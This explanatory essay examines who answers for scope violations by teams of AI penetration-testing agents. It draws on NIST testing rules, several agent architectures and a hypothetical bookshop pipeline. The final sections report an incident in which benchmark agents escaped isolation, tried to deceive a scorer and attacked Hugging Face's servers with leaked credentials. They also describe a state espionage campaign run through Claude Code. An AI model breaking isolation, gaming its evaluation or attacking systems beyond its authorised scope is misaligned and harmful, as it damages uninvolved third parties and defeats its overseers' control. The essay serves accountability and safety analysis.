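# Accountability for Scope Violations by Teams of AI Agents When No Single Component Chooses the Target

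## Authorised scope and the teams of AI agents that test security

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with the owner's agreement, to find weaknesses before a hostile intruder does. Human specialists have long done this work, and in 2025 and 2026 teams of AI agents began to do it too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses a command, runs it through a software tool and reads the result before choosing the next. In a typical team, one agent surveys the systems, another ranks them as targets, a third attempts the attack, and an orchestrator assigns the work. Such a team can attack a system that nobody authorised it to touch, even though no single agent chose that system as a target. Who should answer for the attack depends first on what the owner authorised and how the team divided the work.

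### The owner's consent and the rules of engagement

NIST, the American standards agency, set out the usual method in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). The guide is still in use. FedRAMP's draft *Penetration Test Guidance*, which covers cloud services for the US government, requires testers to comply with it, and GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a government contract template from May 2025, cites it.

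NIST divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, the parties settle the rules and goals, management records its approval, and no testing takes place. In discovery, the testers identify machines and services and compare them with lists of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. The attack phase loops back into discovery because a successful attack often exposes machines the testers could not see before. The list of possible targets therefore keeps growing after the owner has signed the rules, and somebody has to check each new machine against those rules.

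Penetration testers use many of the same commands as criminals, and NIST warns that even experienced testers can damage a system or disable it. The owner's consent distinguishes a test from a crime, because computer-misuse laws generally make unauthorised access an offence. In a worksheet on its *SEC536* page, the security-training organisation SANS gives staying out of prison as a reason to agree the rules properly.

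The consent must also come from someone with the right to give it. A firm that keeps some of its systems on another company's network cannot consent for that company. NIST advises that the network's owner should usually agree in writing too, and it gives similar advice about machines that host several organisations' services. The British government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (last updated in October 2024) requires government digital teams to get explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software they want to include in a test, and to check that the contract gives that consent.

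Rules of engagement are the written terms of a test, covering its scope, the forbidden actions, the hours, the contacts and the conditions for stopping. The scope is the set of systems and kinds of action that the owner has authorised. NIST's template has a section that names every tester and gives the schedule, and another that sets out the criteria for halting the test and the process for restarting it. The section on targets lists authorised and unauthorised addresses. NIST calls it crucial to identify any system that is off limits, on what testers call an exclude list. An organisation might put its payroll database there because a crash would do too much damage. Another section covers what the testers may do to the machines they are allowed to attack, such as whether they may create or change files. On the last page, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management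 sign to confirm that they understand the boundaries.

Some of NIST's advice on following the rules is awkward to apply when the testers are software. NIST says that every assessor should read and understand the document that sets the rules, and that nobody should depart from it without permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or is in command. If a question about scope arises during the test, the assessors and the organisation's named contact should meet to settle it. For Bluetooth devices, which may well belong to a visitor or a neighbour, NIST's general rule is that assessors should scan actively only when they are certain that the organisation owns the devices. This advice assumes that each tester has the whole document and can recognise a doubtful case.

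### What counts as a scope violation

A scope violation is an action that the testing system issues outside the authorised scope, whether or not the action succeeds. Each issued action is a pair $(t, k)$, where $t$ is the system it touches and $k$ is the kind of action, and the scope $S$ is the set of pairs that the owner has authorised. A run, meaning one test from start to finish, violates scope exactly when it issues at least one action outside $S$.

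Under this standard, a single out-of-scope command is a violation, however many authorised commands accompany it. A login attempt on an unauthorised server counts even if the server rejects it, because the server's owner never agreed to receive it. Failed attacks can also do harm. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, point out that a large network scan, usually the first step of a test, can degrade a critical service much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. Because the pair includes the kind of action, crashing an authorised machine is a violation if the rules forbid disruption. A plan that only names a forbidden machine is not a violation, because nothing has been sent to the machine yet.

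The definition does not depend on what anyone knew or intended, so a run can violate scope even if every agent in it worked from a list that looked complete.

Permission is what the software lets an agent do, and authorisation is what the entitled person has allowed. In Lin and colleagues' test, the agents received an account name and password for a university's network, with an instruction to use them only at the listed addresses. The password gave permission on any machine that accepted it, but the authorisation covered only those addresses. When permission extends beyond authorisation, an agent can violate scope by issuing an ordinary command that the software carries out.

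People who ask who should answer for a violation may mean different things. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, face judgement on it and bear the consequences. Organisations can assign it in advance. For example, under the British government's CHECK scheme for approved testing companies, NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* defines a primary team leader as the person accountable for each penetration test, whom the customer can contact throughout. Responsibility concerns whose doing the event was and whether that person deserves blame. A team leader might be accountable for a colleague's mistake that no leader could have foreseen, yet deserve no blame for it.

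Liability is legal exposure to punishment or to paying for harm. The two sides of a test can shift some of it between them by contract. Under the British guidance, government teams confirm that an outside tester is not liable for disruption to the service, but the tester must still report to them what it did and found. NIST envisages the reverse, in which an outside firm takes on some of the risk and may have to pay for damage to the organisation it tests. Either clause is an arrangement between the two parties who signed it, and the owner of a server outside the scope is not one of them.

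### How agent teams divide the work

A component is any part of a testing system that affects what the system does, whether it is an agent or a simple filter. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent carries out a part that another agent assigned, usually with only some of the context. Delegation is passing a task, and the authority to carry it out, from one agent to another. An agent "sees" the scope when the text of the scope is in the input its model uses to produce the next command.

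Designers split the work largely because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and penetration tests produce a great deal of it. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that records the target's operating system and address while gathering information, then asks for both again at the attack stage. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 86 of 203 failures by two openly available Llama models on practice exercises to lost context, more than to any other cause.

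VulnBot runs three roles in sequence: reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. Within each role, a Planner writes a list of tasks and records the dependencies between them. A Generator turns each task into a command, an Executor runs the command and returns the output, and a Summarizer condenses the useful results for the next role.

The prompt that opens each of the three roles' planning sessions includes the user's description of the target, so the Planner sees it every time. That prompt has a field for the target but none for exclusions, though a user could write exclusions into the description. A second prompt opens the session that turns each task into detailed steps. It doesn't include the target description, so if a task carried a wrong address, nothing in that prompt would contradict it. The user and the Planner share the choice of target, since the user names the machine and the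 Planner decides what on it to go after, while the Executor carries out the actions.

Experiments with VulnBot suggest that giving every role the full record instead of a summary would greatly reduce performance. When Kong and colleagues removed the Summarizer, the number of subtasks that VulnBot completed on a set of realistic exercises fell from 55 to 27. Removing the specialised roles instead brought it down to 32, and removing the task graph to 37. The variant without a Summarizer also lost the communication between roles, so it was not a clean comparison of summaries with full records, but it does show how heavily the design depends on condensed messages. All the trials used practice targets, where a mistake could not hurt anyone.

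MAPTA, the system described in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025), tests web applications using a single planner. This planner, the Coordinator, receives the target description, identifies and prioritises possible lines of attack, and decides at each step whether to run a command itself or delegate. Sandbox agents carry out the delegated tasks, and a Validation agent runs candidate attacks to establish whether the weaknesses are real. The Coordinator therefore chooses which attacks to pursue, but all three kinds of agent can act.

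Each sandbox agent has its own context, which keeps it focused and keeps the Coordinator's context short. However, all of them share one container, a walled-off software workspace, including its files, credentials and earlier findings. A new subagent can use everything in the container from the moment it starts, but it learns what it is authorised to test only from the task the Coordinator writes for it. The Validation agent checks whether an attack works by carrying it out, and does not check whether the attack is within the authorised scope.

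MAPTA's results provide little evidence about scope violations by teams of agents. The system solved 76.9 per cent of 104 benchmark challenges, but the Coordinator worked alone on those. The whole team found 19 vulnerabilities in ten open-source applications, but David and Gervais ran the applications as isolated local copies, so the agents could not reach any third party.

A more cautious design has a person decide when the agents move from scanning to attack. In *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Somma, Großpointner and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the range of addresses, and the agents plan and act freely within a mode such as scanning. A human operator is responsible for switching the mode to exploitation. The operator approves the kind of activity, but the Planner still writes the individual tasks, including the target address of each.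 Somma and colleagues tested the system on a simulated factory network of a few machines.

ARTEMIS, built by Lin and colleagues, raises the question of scope most sharply because it searches thousands of machines and chooses among them. Its orchestrator, called the supervisor, is given a task that includes the full scope, with the authorised address ranges and a list of constraints. The first constraint forbids access to any address outside those ranges. The supervisor can start any number of subagents, but a separate module writes their standing instructions for each task, to keep the supervisor's context clear. Lin and colleagues call this step critical to keeping ARTEMIS within scope. The limits a subagent receives therefore depend on what the module writes for it and what the supervisor adds.

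In ARTEMIS, too, no single component picks the targets. Lin and colleagues reproduce one log in which a scanning subagent returns a report that groups machines under a heading for immediate exploitation and proposes next steps for them. The supervisor reads the report and decides to stop the scanner and start new subagents to attack those machines.

The last component, the triager, reviews findings before they go into the final report. It first checks that a finding describes a plausible weakness, lies within the scope and is not a duplicate, and only then tries to reproduce it. This order protects outside systems from the triager's own commands. However, the subagent that made the discovery has already issued its commands by the time the supervisor submits the finding, so the check can keep a forbidden system out of the report but cannot prevent a violation by that subagent.

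### ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on the public and private computer-science networks of a large research university. The scope was 12 subnets (blocks of network addresses) containing about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals attacked the same networks for a flat fee of $2,000 each. They had a student-level account, a list of the subnets and instructions to avoid destructive actions. The university's disclosure policy gave them safe harbour, which protects testers who follow the policy.

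Two configurations of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, but the comparison with ten professional testers counted only the first ten hours. One configuration, which used a mixture of models from several companies to supervise, submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second, ahead of nine of the professionals. The other, which ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, but only 55 per cent were valid, and it beat five of the professionals. The GPT-5 configuration cost about 18 dollars an hour, compared with 60 for a professional tester.

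Part of ARTEMIS's advantage came from working on several things at once. When a scan found something interesting, the supervisor immediately started a subagent to investigate it, and up to eight subagents ran in parallel. One of the professionals noticed a vulnerable directory server and made a note to look into it later, but never did.

Lin and colleagues also tried other agent systems, but could not give all of them the full rules. MAPTA and Incalmo could accept only the list of targets, not the accompanying constraints. Neither produced a finding, because MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance.

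The researchers relied on people to supervise scope. Out-of-scope activity meant interacting with any system not explicitly listed in the approved subnets, and the definition expressly included other parts of the university's own infrastructure, outside vendors and cloud providers. Unsafe activity was a separate category that covered actions such as causing an outage or locking users out of their accounts. Where the rules forbid such actions, they are also scope violations under the definition above, which covers kinds of action as well as systems. Computer science students with security experience, trained by the university's IT department, watched every session in real time and could end it by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting that machine's network connection. A member of the IT staff monitored the network at the same time.

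Nobody observed any out-of-scope activity. This is encouraging evidence that an agent team can respect a boundary on a real network, and it is scarce because VulnBot and MAPTA faced only practice targets and local copies. But it comes from two runs of ARTEMIS and a handful of runs of weaker systems, all under constant watch. The defenders also knew about the test and manually approved some flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. Human monitoring is a limited safeguard too, because unless the monitor spots the plan before the command goes out, ending the session can only contain a violation that has already happened.

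The boundary was also easy to check. Any component that has an address and the list of 12 ranges can determine whether the address is in scope. Many real scopes depend on facts that an address does not show, such as who operates the machine.

### The bookshop example

Suppose a bookshop agrees to let a team of four agents test its systems. The rules of engagement authorise attacks on all subdomains of northgate.example, the shop's web address, but exclude systems that third parties run. A subdomain is a name that the shop can point at any machine, including one that belongs to somebody else. One subdomain, orders.northgate.example, points to a server that a supplier runs. That server is out of scope because the exclusion covers it, even though its name fits the first rule.

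The orchestrator holds the rules. The other agents have only their own tasks and whatever reaches them from their colleagues.

| Component | What it has | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance agent | The task of listing the shop's subdomains, and public records that show a supplier runs the orders server | Puts orders.northgate.example on the list | The name and the server's address, with no mention of the supplier |
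| Selection agent | The list | Ranks orders.northgate.example first, on the assumption that an earlier step filtered the list | The ranking |
| Orchestrator | The ranking and the rules of engagement | Compares the name with the authorised subdomains and finds a match | The server's numerical address alone |
| Exploit agent | The address | Attacks, on the assumption that the orchestrator cleared the address | Nothing further |

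An agent makes this kind of assumption when its output treats as settled a point that its input leaves open, even if the agent never states the assumption.

The reconnaissance agent found out about the supplier from public records, without contacting the server. The first scope violation was therefore the first command that the exploit agent sent to the server, whether or not the server accepted it. The exploit agent had permission, in that its software could reach the address and sent what the model wrote, but it had no authorisation. The bookshop had withheld authorisation, and could not have granted it without the supplier's consent. Before the attack, the reconnaissance agent had the fact about the supplier and the orchestrator had the rule against third-party systems, but no component had both.

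## What it means for no single component to choose the target

In the bookshop example, every agent contributed to the attack on the supplier's server. One of them may still have chosen the server, because a choice can be hard to spot among many contributions. Breaking the decision into its parts can help us find out whether one did.

### The five parts of a targeting decision

A targeting decision is the choice of which system to attack, including the judgement that the attack is permitted. It has five parts: finding a candidate, judging it useful, judging it permitted, committing effort to it, and acting. A human tester working alone does all five, often within a minute, and can answer questions about any of them afterwards. Agent teams divide them among components. In ARTEMIS, for instance, a scanning subagent found and ranked candidates, the supervisor committed effort, and new subagents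 acted.

Judging whether a target is permitted differs from the other four parts because an attack can go ahead without it. An agent can't attack a machine that nobody has found, and finding, ranking, assigning and attacking all leave a record, such as a list or a command. A skipped permission check may leave no record, because the next agent receives the same address whether an earlier agent cleared it or never checked it.

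A person's approval may also cover only some parts of choosing a target. The operator who switches Somma and colleagues' agents to exploitation commits effort, but that approval doesn't show that anyone decided a particular address was permitted.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, describes an agent team's decision as a graph of delegated sub-decisions with no single identifiable point of decision. That description also fits any team that delegates, including one whose orchestrator checks every address, so a single component can still choose the target when the decision is distributed in this way.

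Under a more useful test, a component or person chose the target if they decided, rightly or wrongly, whether the attack was permitted, and that decision determined whether the attack went ahead. A component or person that knew the target was forbidden and sent the team there anyway also chose it.

### Three situations that look alike

People might say "nobody decided" about three quite different situations.

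One is a hidden chooser, a single component that did choose the target but whose choice is obscured by the activity of the others. Suppose the bookshop's orchestrator had looked up the orders server and concluded from an outdated record that the shop ran it. The other three agents would have behaved as before, but the orchestrator would have chosen the target by mistake.

Another case is a combined judgement, in which several components each answer a question relevant to whether an action is permitted, and a rule turns their answers into a decision that none of them controls.

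The remaining possibility is a missing judgement, where no component judged the target permitted because each assumed that another had.

These situations call for different repairs. A hidden chooser can be given better information or instructions. For a combined judgement, the rule for combining the answers has to change. Neither repair helps with a missing judgement, because no component answered the question. Somebody has to assign the question to a component and give it the means to answer.

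### How separate judgements can combine into an attack

A team can attack a machine that most of its agents think it should leave alone, even if every agent reasons consistently. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the underlying problem the discursive dilemma and illustrates it with three judges, who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only that there was a breach, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each condition, but only one judge would find the defendant liable.

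The same pattern can arise when three agents judge whether a host (a machine on a network) belongs to the client and whether the rules allow the proposed test. The test is permitted only if both answers are yes.

| | Is the host the client's? | Is the test allowed? | Should the team attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

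The result depends on which votes the software counts. In what List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach, it takes a vote on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results. Both premises pass by two to one, so the team attacks. If the software counts the agents' conclusions instead, the attack loses by two to one.

Agent A judged the attack permitted, but its answer didn't determine the result. If B and C had rejected the same premise, the attack would have failed whatever A answered. Although B and C each rejected the attack, each also cast a vote that the attack needed to go ahead.

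With three premises, the team can attack even though every agent objects. Suppose the test must also fall within the agreed hours, and each of the three agents rejects a different condition. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so a premise-driven team attacks. List and Pettit give an example of this pattern in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure.

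Replacing majority voting with some other even-handed rule doesn't remove the problem. Let $P$ be the claim that the host is the client's and $Q$ the claim that the test is allowed. The group wants a set of judgements that takes a position on every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee this for $P$, $Q$ and "$P$ and $Q$" while meeting three conditions:

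- it accepts every combination of consistent individual views
- it gives no individual's views special weight
- it treats every proposition in the same way.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It can appoint an authority whose judgements become the group's, as a designer might by letting an orchestrator make the final decision, and one component then chooses for the team. Or it can give the premises priority over the conclusion, which makes the group consistent but, in the table's example, also produces the attack.

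A third escape is to let the group leave some questions undecided. List and Pettit cite a result for votes on $k$ propositions: if the group accepts a proposition only when more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support it, the group never contradicts itself. The two premises and the conclusion make $k = 3$, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, which here means all three agents. Neither premise in the table passes, and the team doesn't attack. List and Pettit warn that groups that wait for so much agreement usually get nothing done. A security testing team can tolerate inaction better than most groups, because it can leave a doubtful machine alone while somebody asks the client.

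Agent teams do vote. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers several kinds of vote, including simple votes, rankings and lists of approved answers, as well as a protocol in which a separate judge agent writes the final answer. But in these voting protocols the agents vote on whole answers, and a team that voted that way would spare the host in the table. The dilemma arises when software collects a verdict on each condition and then combines the verdicts, as an automated checklist might. VulnBot, MAPTA and ARTEMIS route their choices through a planner or supervisor. The dilemma therefore proves that such an attack is possible, but it is not evidence that one has happened.

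A vote on whole answers can pick the wrong one when the facts that favour the right one are held by individual members. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. The evidence they shared favoured the wrong option, but individual members held facts that should have decided the vote for the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

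The tasks were choices such as hiring and buying property, so the figures don't apply directly to security tests. But they suggest that a vote would be a weak safeguard if only one agent knew that a supplier ran the server.

### Why the bookshop's attack had no chooser

Between them, the bookshop's four agents found the orders server, judged it useful, committed effort to it and attacked it. Those steps do not include judging that the server was permitted.

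The orchestrator came closest to deciding that the target was in scope, because it matched the server's name to the rules. But it checked only the name, and passed the address on as though somebody had also checked who ran the server. The selection and exploit agents each assumed that an earlier step had dealt with permission. The reconnaissance agent had the supplier's name, but its task was to list subdomains, so it never considered permission.

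Nobody asked the agents who ran the server, so the team never made a judgement about it. A different voting rule would have changed nothing, because the agents gave no conflicting answers for it to combine. Asking the reconnaissance agent who ran the server might have prevented the attack.

In the bookshop example, the orchestrator reached no view about who ran the server. One could still describe this as a careless decision, which would make the orchestrator a hidden chooser, but even a careless decision requires some view on that question, however badly founded.

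### Who chose the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 seems at first to be a real attack in which no one chose the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers' software divided that work among subagents, whose tasks looked legitimate individually.

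Human operators nevertheless chose the target organisation at the start of each campaign. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic reproduces, the agents worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the attack.

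At the level of organisations, people chose the campaign's targets, though their role was hidden. The division of labour is weak evidence of who chose, because an operator can set a target by typing one name.

Inside the networks, however, Anthropic describes the agents as moving between machines with "self-directed targeting", while the operators reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. The agents therefore selected many of the individual machines. Whether a person chose "the target" depends on whether the word means a company or one of its databases. For scope violations, the relevant unit is the system a command touches, so an investigator would have to ask who chose each machine.

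GTG-1002's operators knew they had no permission. No owner had agreed to a test, so the authorised scope was empty and every command fell outside it. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. An agent that believed them relied on someone else's word about permission, much as the bookshop's exploit agent relied on the orchestrator. But the bookshop's agents relied on a check that nobody had made, rather than on a lie.

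Anthropic could see only how GTG-1002 used Claude, so it could not observe how the group drew up its list of organisations, or whether one person or a committee did so.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson uses the campaign to argue that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. The campaign supports this, because agents given harmless-looking tasks together carried out an intrusion. But safeguards can fail this way even when a person has chosen the target.

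### Whether an orchestrator or a designer always decides

A sceptic might reply that someone always chooses the target. On this view, the orchestrator chooses it when assigning the work, or, if the orchestrator only follows a procedure, the person who designed the procedure chose it.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, offer a precise way to test whether a single component chose the target. They model a group decision as a tree of steps that ends in yes or no. An agent is a "dictator" at a step if, from that point, it can guarantee either outcome whatever the others do. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some step on the path to it, the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome. This definition concerns power and leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

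Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see the earlier steps, every possible outcome has a responsible agent if and only if every path through the tree includes a dictator.

In one example, a dean can decide a question or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, but the dean could have guaranteed either one before handing the question over. In another, a president must authorise a missile launch and two officers must turn their keys together. If the missiles launch, each of the three could have prevented it. If an officer refuses, nobody is responsible in this sense for the failure to launch, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

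The three agents in the discursive dilemma are like the committee. An orchestrator that can overrule their vote is like the dean, and the sceptic is right about it, but one that only counts the votes has no such power. Agent B could have stopped the attack by voting against a premise it accepted, but it couldn't have been sure this would work without knowing how the others were voting.

#### Fixed pipelines

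In a fixed pipeline such as the bookshop's, agents act one after another. The exploit agent acts last and can send or withhold the command, so it is a dictator at that step. This at first seems to strengthen the sceptic's case, but it means that the agent with the final say knew the least about the server.

The result is odd because the theorem assumes everyone can see what has already happened. Naumov and Tao use drawing straws to illustrate the problem. If Alice hides which straw is long, one of Bob's choices would win, but he doesn't know which. So they hold an agent responsible only if it also knew how to prevent the outcome.

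The exploit agent was in much the same position as Bob. Its job was to attack authorised machines and leave others alone, but it couldn't tell from the bare address which kind this was. It could have avoided every violation by refusing every address, but then the test could not have gone ahead.

The orchestrator was better placed to decide, because it held the rule against third-party systems and could have withheld the address until another agent confirmed who ran the server. The sceptic is right that somebody in this pipeline could have decided whether the server was a permitted target, but the orchestrator didn't decide, because it never considered the question. Whether it or anyone behind it deserves blame for that is a separate question.

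Experiments on other tasks suggest that the agent with the final say often adds little judgement. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the review of papers for a machine-learning conference. One agent, the area chair, read the reviews and made a recommendation. Another, the program chair, received the same papers and reviews, plus the recommendation, and made the final decision.

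The researchers built cases in which three vague reviews opposed the paper's historical outcome and one specific review supported it. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 of these cases. When the researchers told the program chair to decide independently and to overrule recommendations based only on counting votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that the program chair failed to make its own judgment, because both agents read the same material. The final decisions followed the vague majority in 20 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of this reflected the models' own opinions of the papers, but averaged across models, they reached the majority's verdict 17 percentage points more often than when they read only the paper. Instructions that spelled out the chairs' duties eliminated this increase.

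Senior agents did much better when they could check a claim against a record. Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in the arguments put to a simulated judge, which also had the correct case record. The judge repeated the error as fact in only 2.9 per cent of rulings. An orchestrator might therefore catch a bad address if it had the supplier's name to check it against, which the bookshop's orchestrator did not have.

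The designer of a fixed pipeline has a different kind of control, deciding which component asks which question and how the answers are combined. In the discursive dilemma, whether the team attacks depends on whether the pipeline counts premises or conclusions. But the designer usually makes that choice before anyone has found the host. Unlike the dean, who knows which question is going to the committee, the designer of the bookshop's team may never have heard of the supplier.

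Some designers choose targets. A designer who tells a team to attack every name on a list without further checks has decided in advance that every target on it is permitted. More often, the designer decides how the team will choose targets, and may leave out a necessary check. The designer is a person outside the team, so even when the designer chose the target, it can still be true that no component did.

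#### Groups that organise themselves

The sceptic's argument is weakest for groups that have no orchestrator and were not designed as a team. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that agents may sometimes combine their skills by communicating directly, without a central orchestrator. They also suggest that such a group may have goals distinct from its members' goals, in which case the group itself could choose the target. Such groups already exist. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face.

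Giving one agent a title may not make it the decision-maker either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some swarms received only a general instruction to form teams, while in others the prompt named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were poor in both cases, but this is weak evidence about who decides, because it concerns the quality of the games and not whose orders the agents followed.

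In a group of equals, each agent can decline to join an attack, but none can guarantee that the others will stop, so no agent is a dictator over what the group does. But a single command is enough to violate scope, and the first agent to send one may have found the machine, judged it permitted and attacked it without help. If so, that agent is a hidden chooser, even if hundreds join later. Another agent may join because it takes the earlier attacks as a sign that somebody cleared the target. If nobody did, that agent is relying on a missing judgement. The size of the group doesn't distinguish these cases, so an investigator has to look at what each agent knew when it sent its first command.

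## How a group of AI agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not set the agents up as a team or given them a leader, which raises the question of whether any of them chose the target. That question is easier to answer here than in most incidents because OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

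Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, produced one with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their account focuses on what the agents did and wrote from 7 to 13 July. The other, a technical report by OpenAI, also covers the preceding months and how the company's staff responded.

### The test and its scope

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, intending each to work alone. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that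 normally block dangerous hacking requests.

The task allowed each agent to attack only its own target, using only the specified weakness, and the instructions included a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's report did not include the prompt, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, so outsiders can't check whether it mentioned other companies' systems. Whatever the prompt contained, Hugging Face was out of scope because it had not agreed to be tested.

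Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that an agent cannot exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the targets through the intended weakness, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and those with impossible tasks spent much of that time looking for another way to pass.

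### From a request for help to an attack

The agents got past the isolation that should have kept them away from one another and from the internet.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages on what became a message board. One of them worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, and another confirmed the method against a real flag. From then on, the agents could produce the right answer to any task without solving it.

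The agents didn't think the answers, known as flags, would count. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI's version had no such check and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to deceive the check they expected, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

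PHASEONE10841 took the first step on the morning of 9 July, when it noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. The dataset's owner had to approve each user, so PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. At this point the agents were trying to access one dataset, and nobody had proposed attacking the company's servers.

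About a day later, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. METR reports two credentials and OpenAI reports 14. For the rest of 10 July, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. The datasets' owners approved a few agents and didn't reply to others.

Early on 11 July, 38148c found a weakness that made a Hugging Face server disclose data it should have kept private. An agent called CURRENT reproduced the result and posted it. Another, MARB051, had been working on a way to interfere with the scorer but decided the new discovery mattered more. It posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise work on Hugging Face. Over the following hours, the proportion of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

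That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained the ability to run commands on the company's servers. It and an agent called LILY then started assigning other agents to parts of the attack. By OpenAI's count, agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but could not establish why. None of the 11 agents that it ranked as the attack's most important coordinators was still running after that morning. Other agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

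### How many agents took part and which ones led

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began and found that over 90 per cent joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly.

METR counted an agent as taking part if it attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped, such as searching the internet for credentials, so the number of agents that sent commands to Hugging Face's servers may be well below 700. Fewer than one in ten of the long-standing agents stayed out, so most of the other 500 or so did not refuse to take part. Many had probably stopped running before the attack or found the board after it faded.

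The board's most active coordinator was an agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI withheld), but it did not lead the attack. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes on 9 July, and PHASEONE[big] began organising hundreds of agents to find ways round the scorer. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big].

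PHASEONE[big] gave the most orders, but it did not pick Hugging Face as the target. Finding Hugging Face credentials does not seem to have been a priority for it. It sent assignments related to the attack only once the attack was under way, hoping that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran the test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it appeared to lose interest.

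### Why agents joined

METR used AI agents to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. on 11 July. The analysis tagged every reason an agent appeared to give in its transcript, so most agents have several tags.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
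| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's own target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

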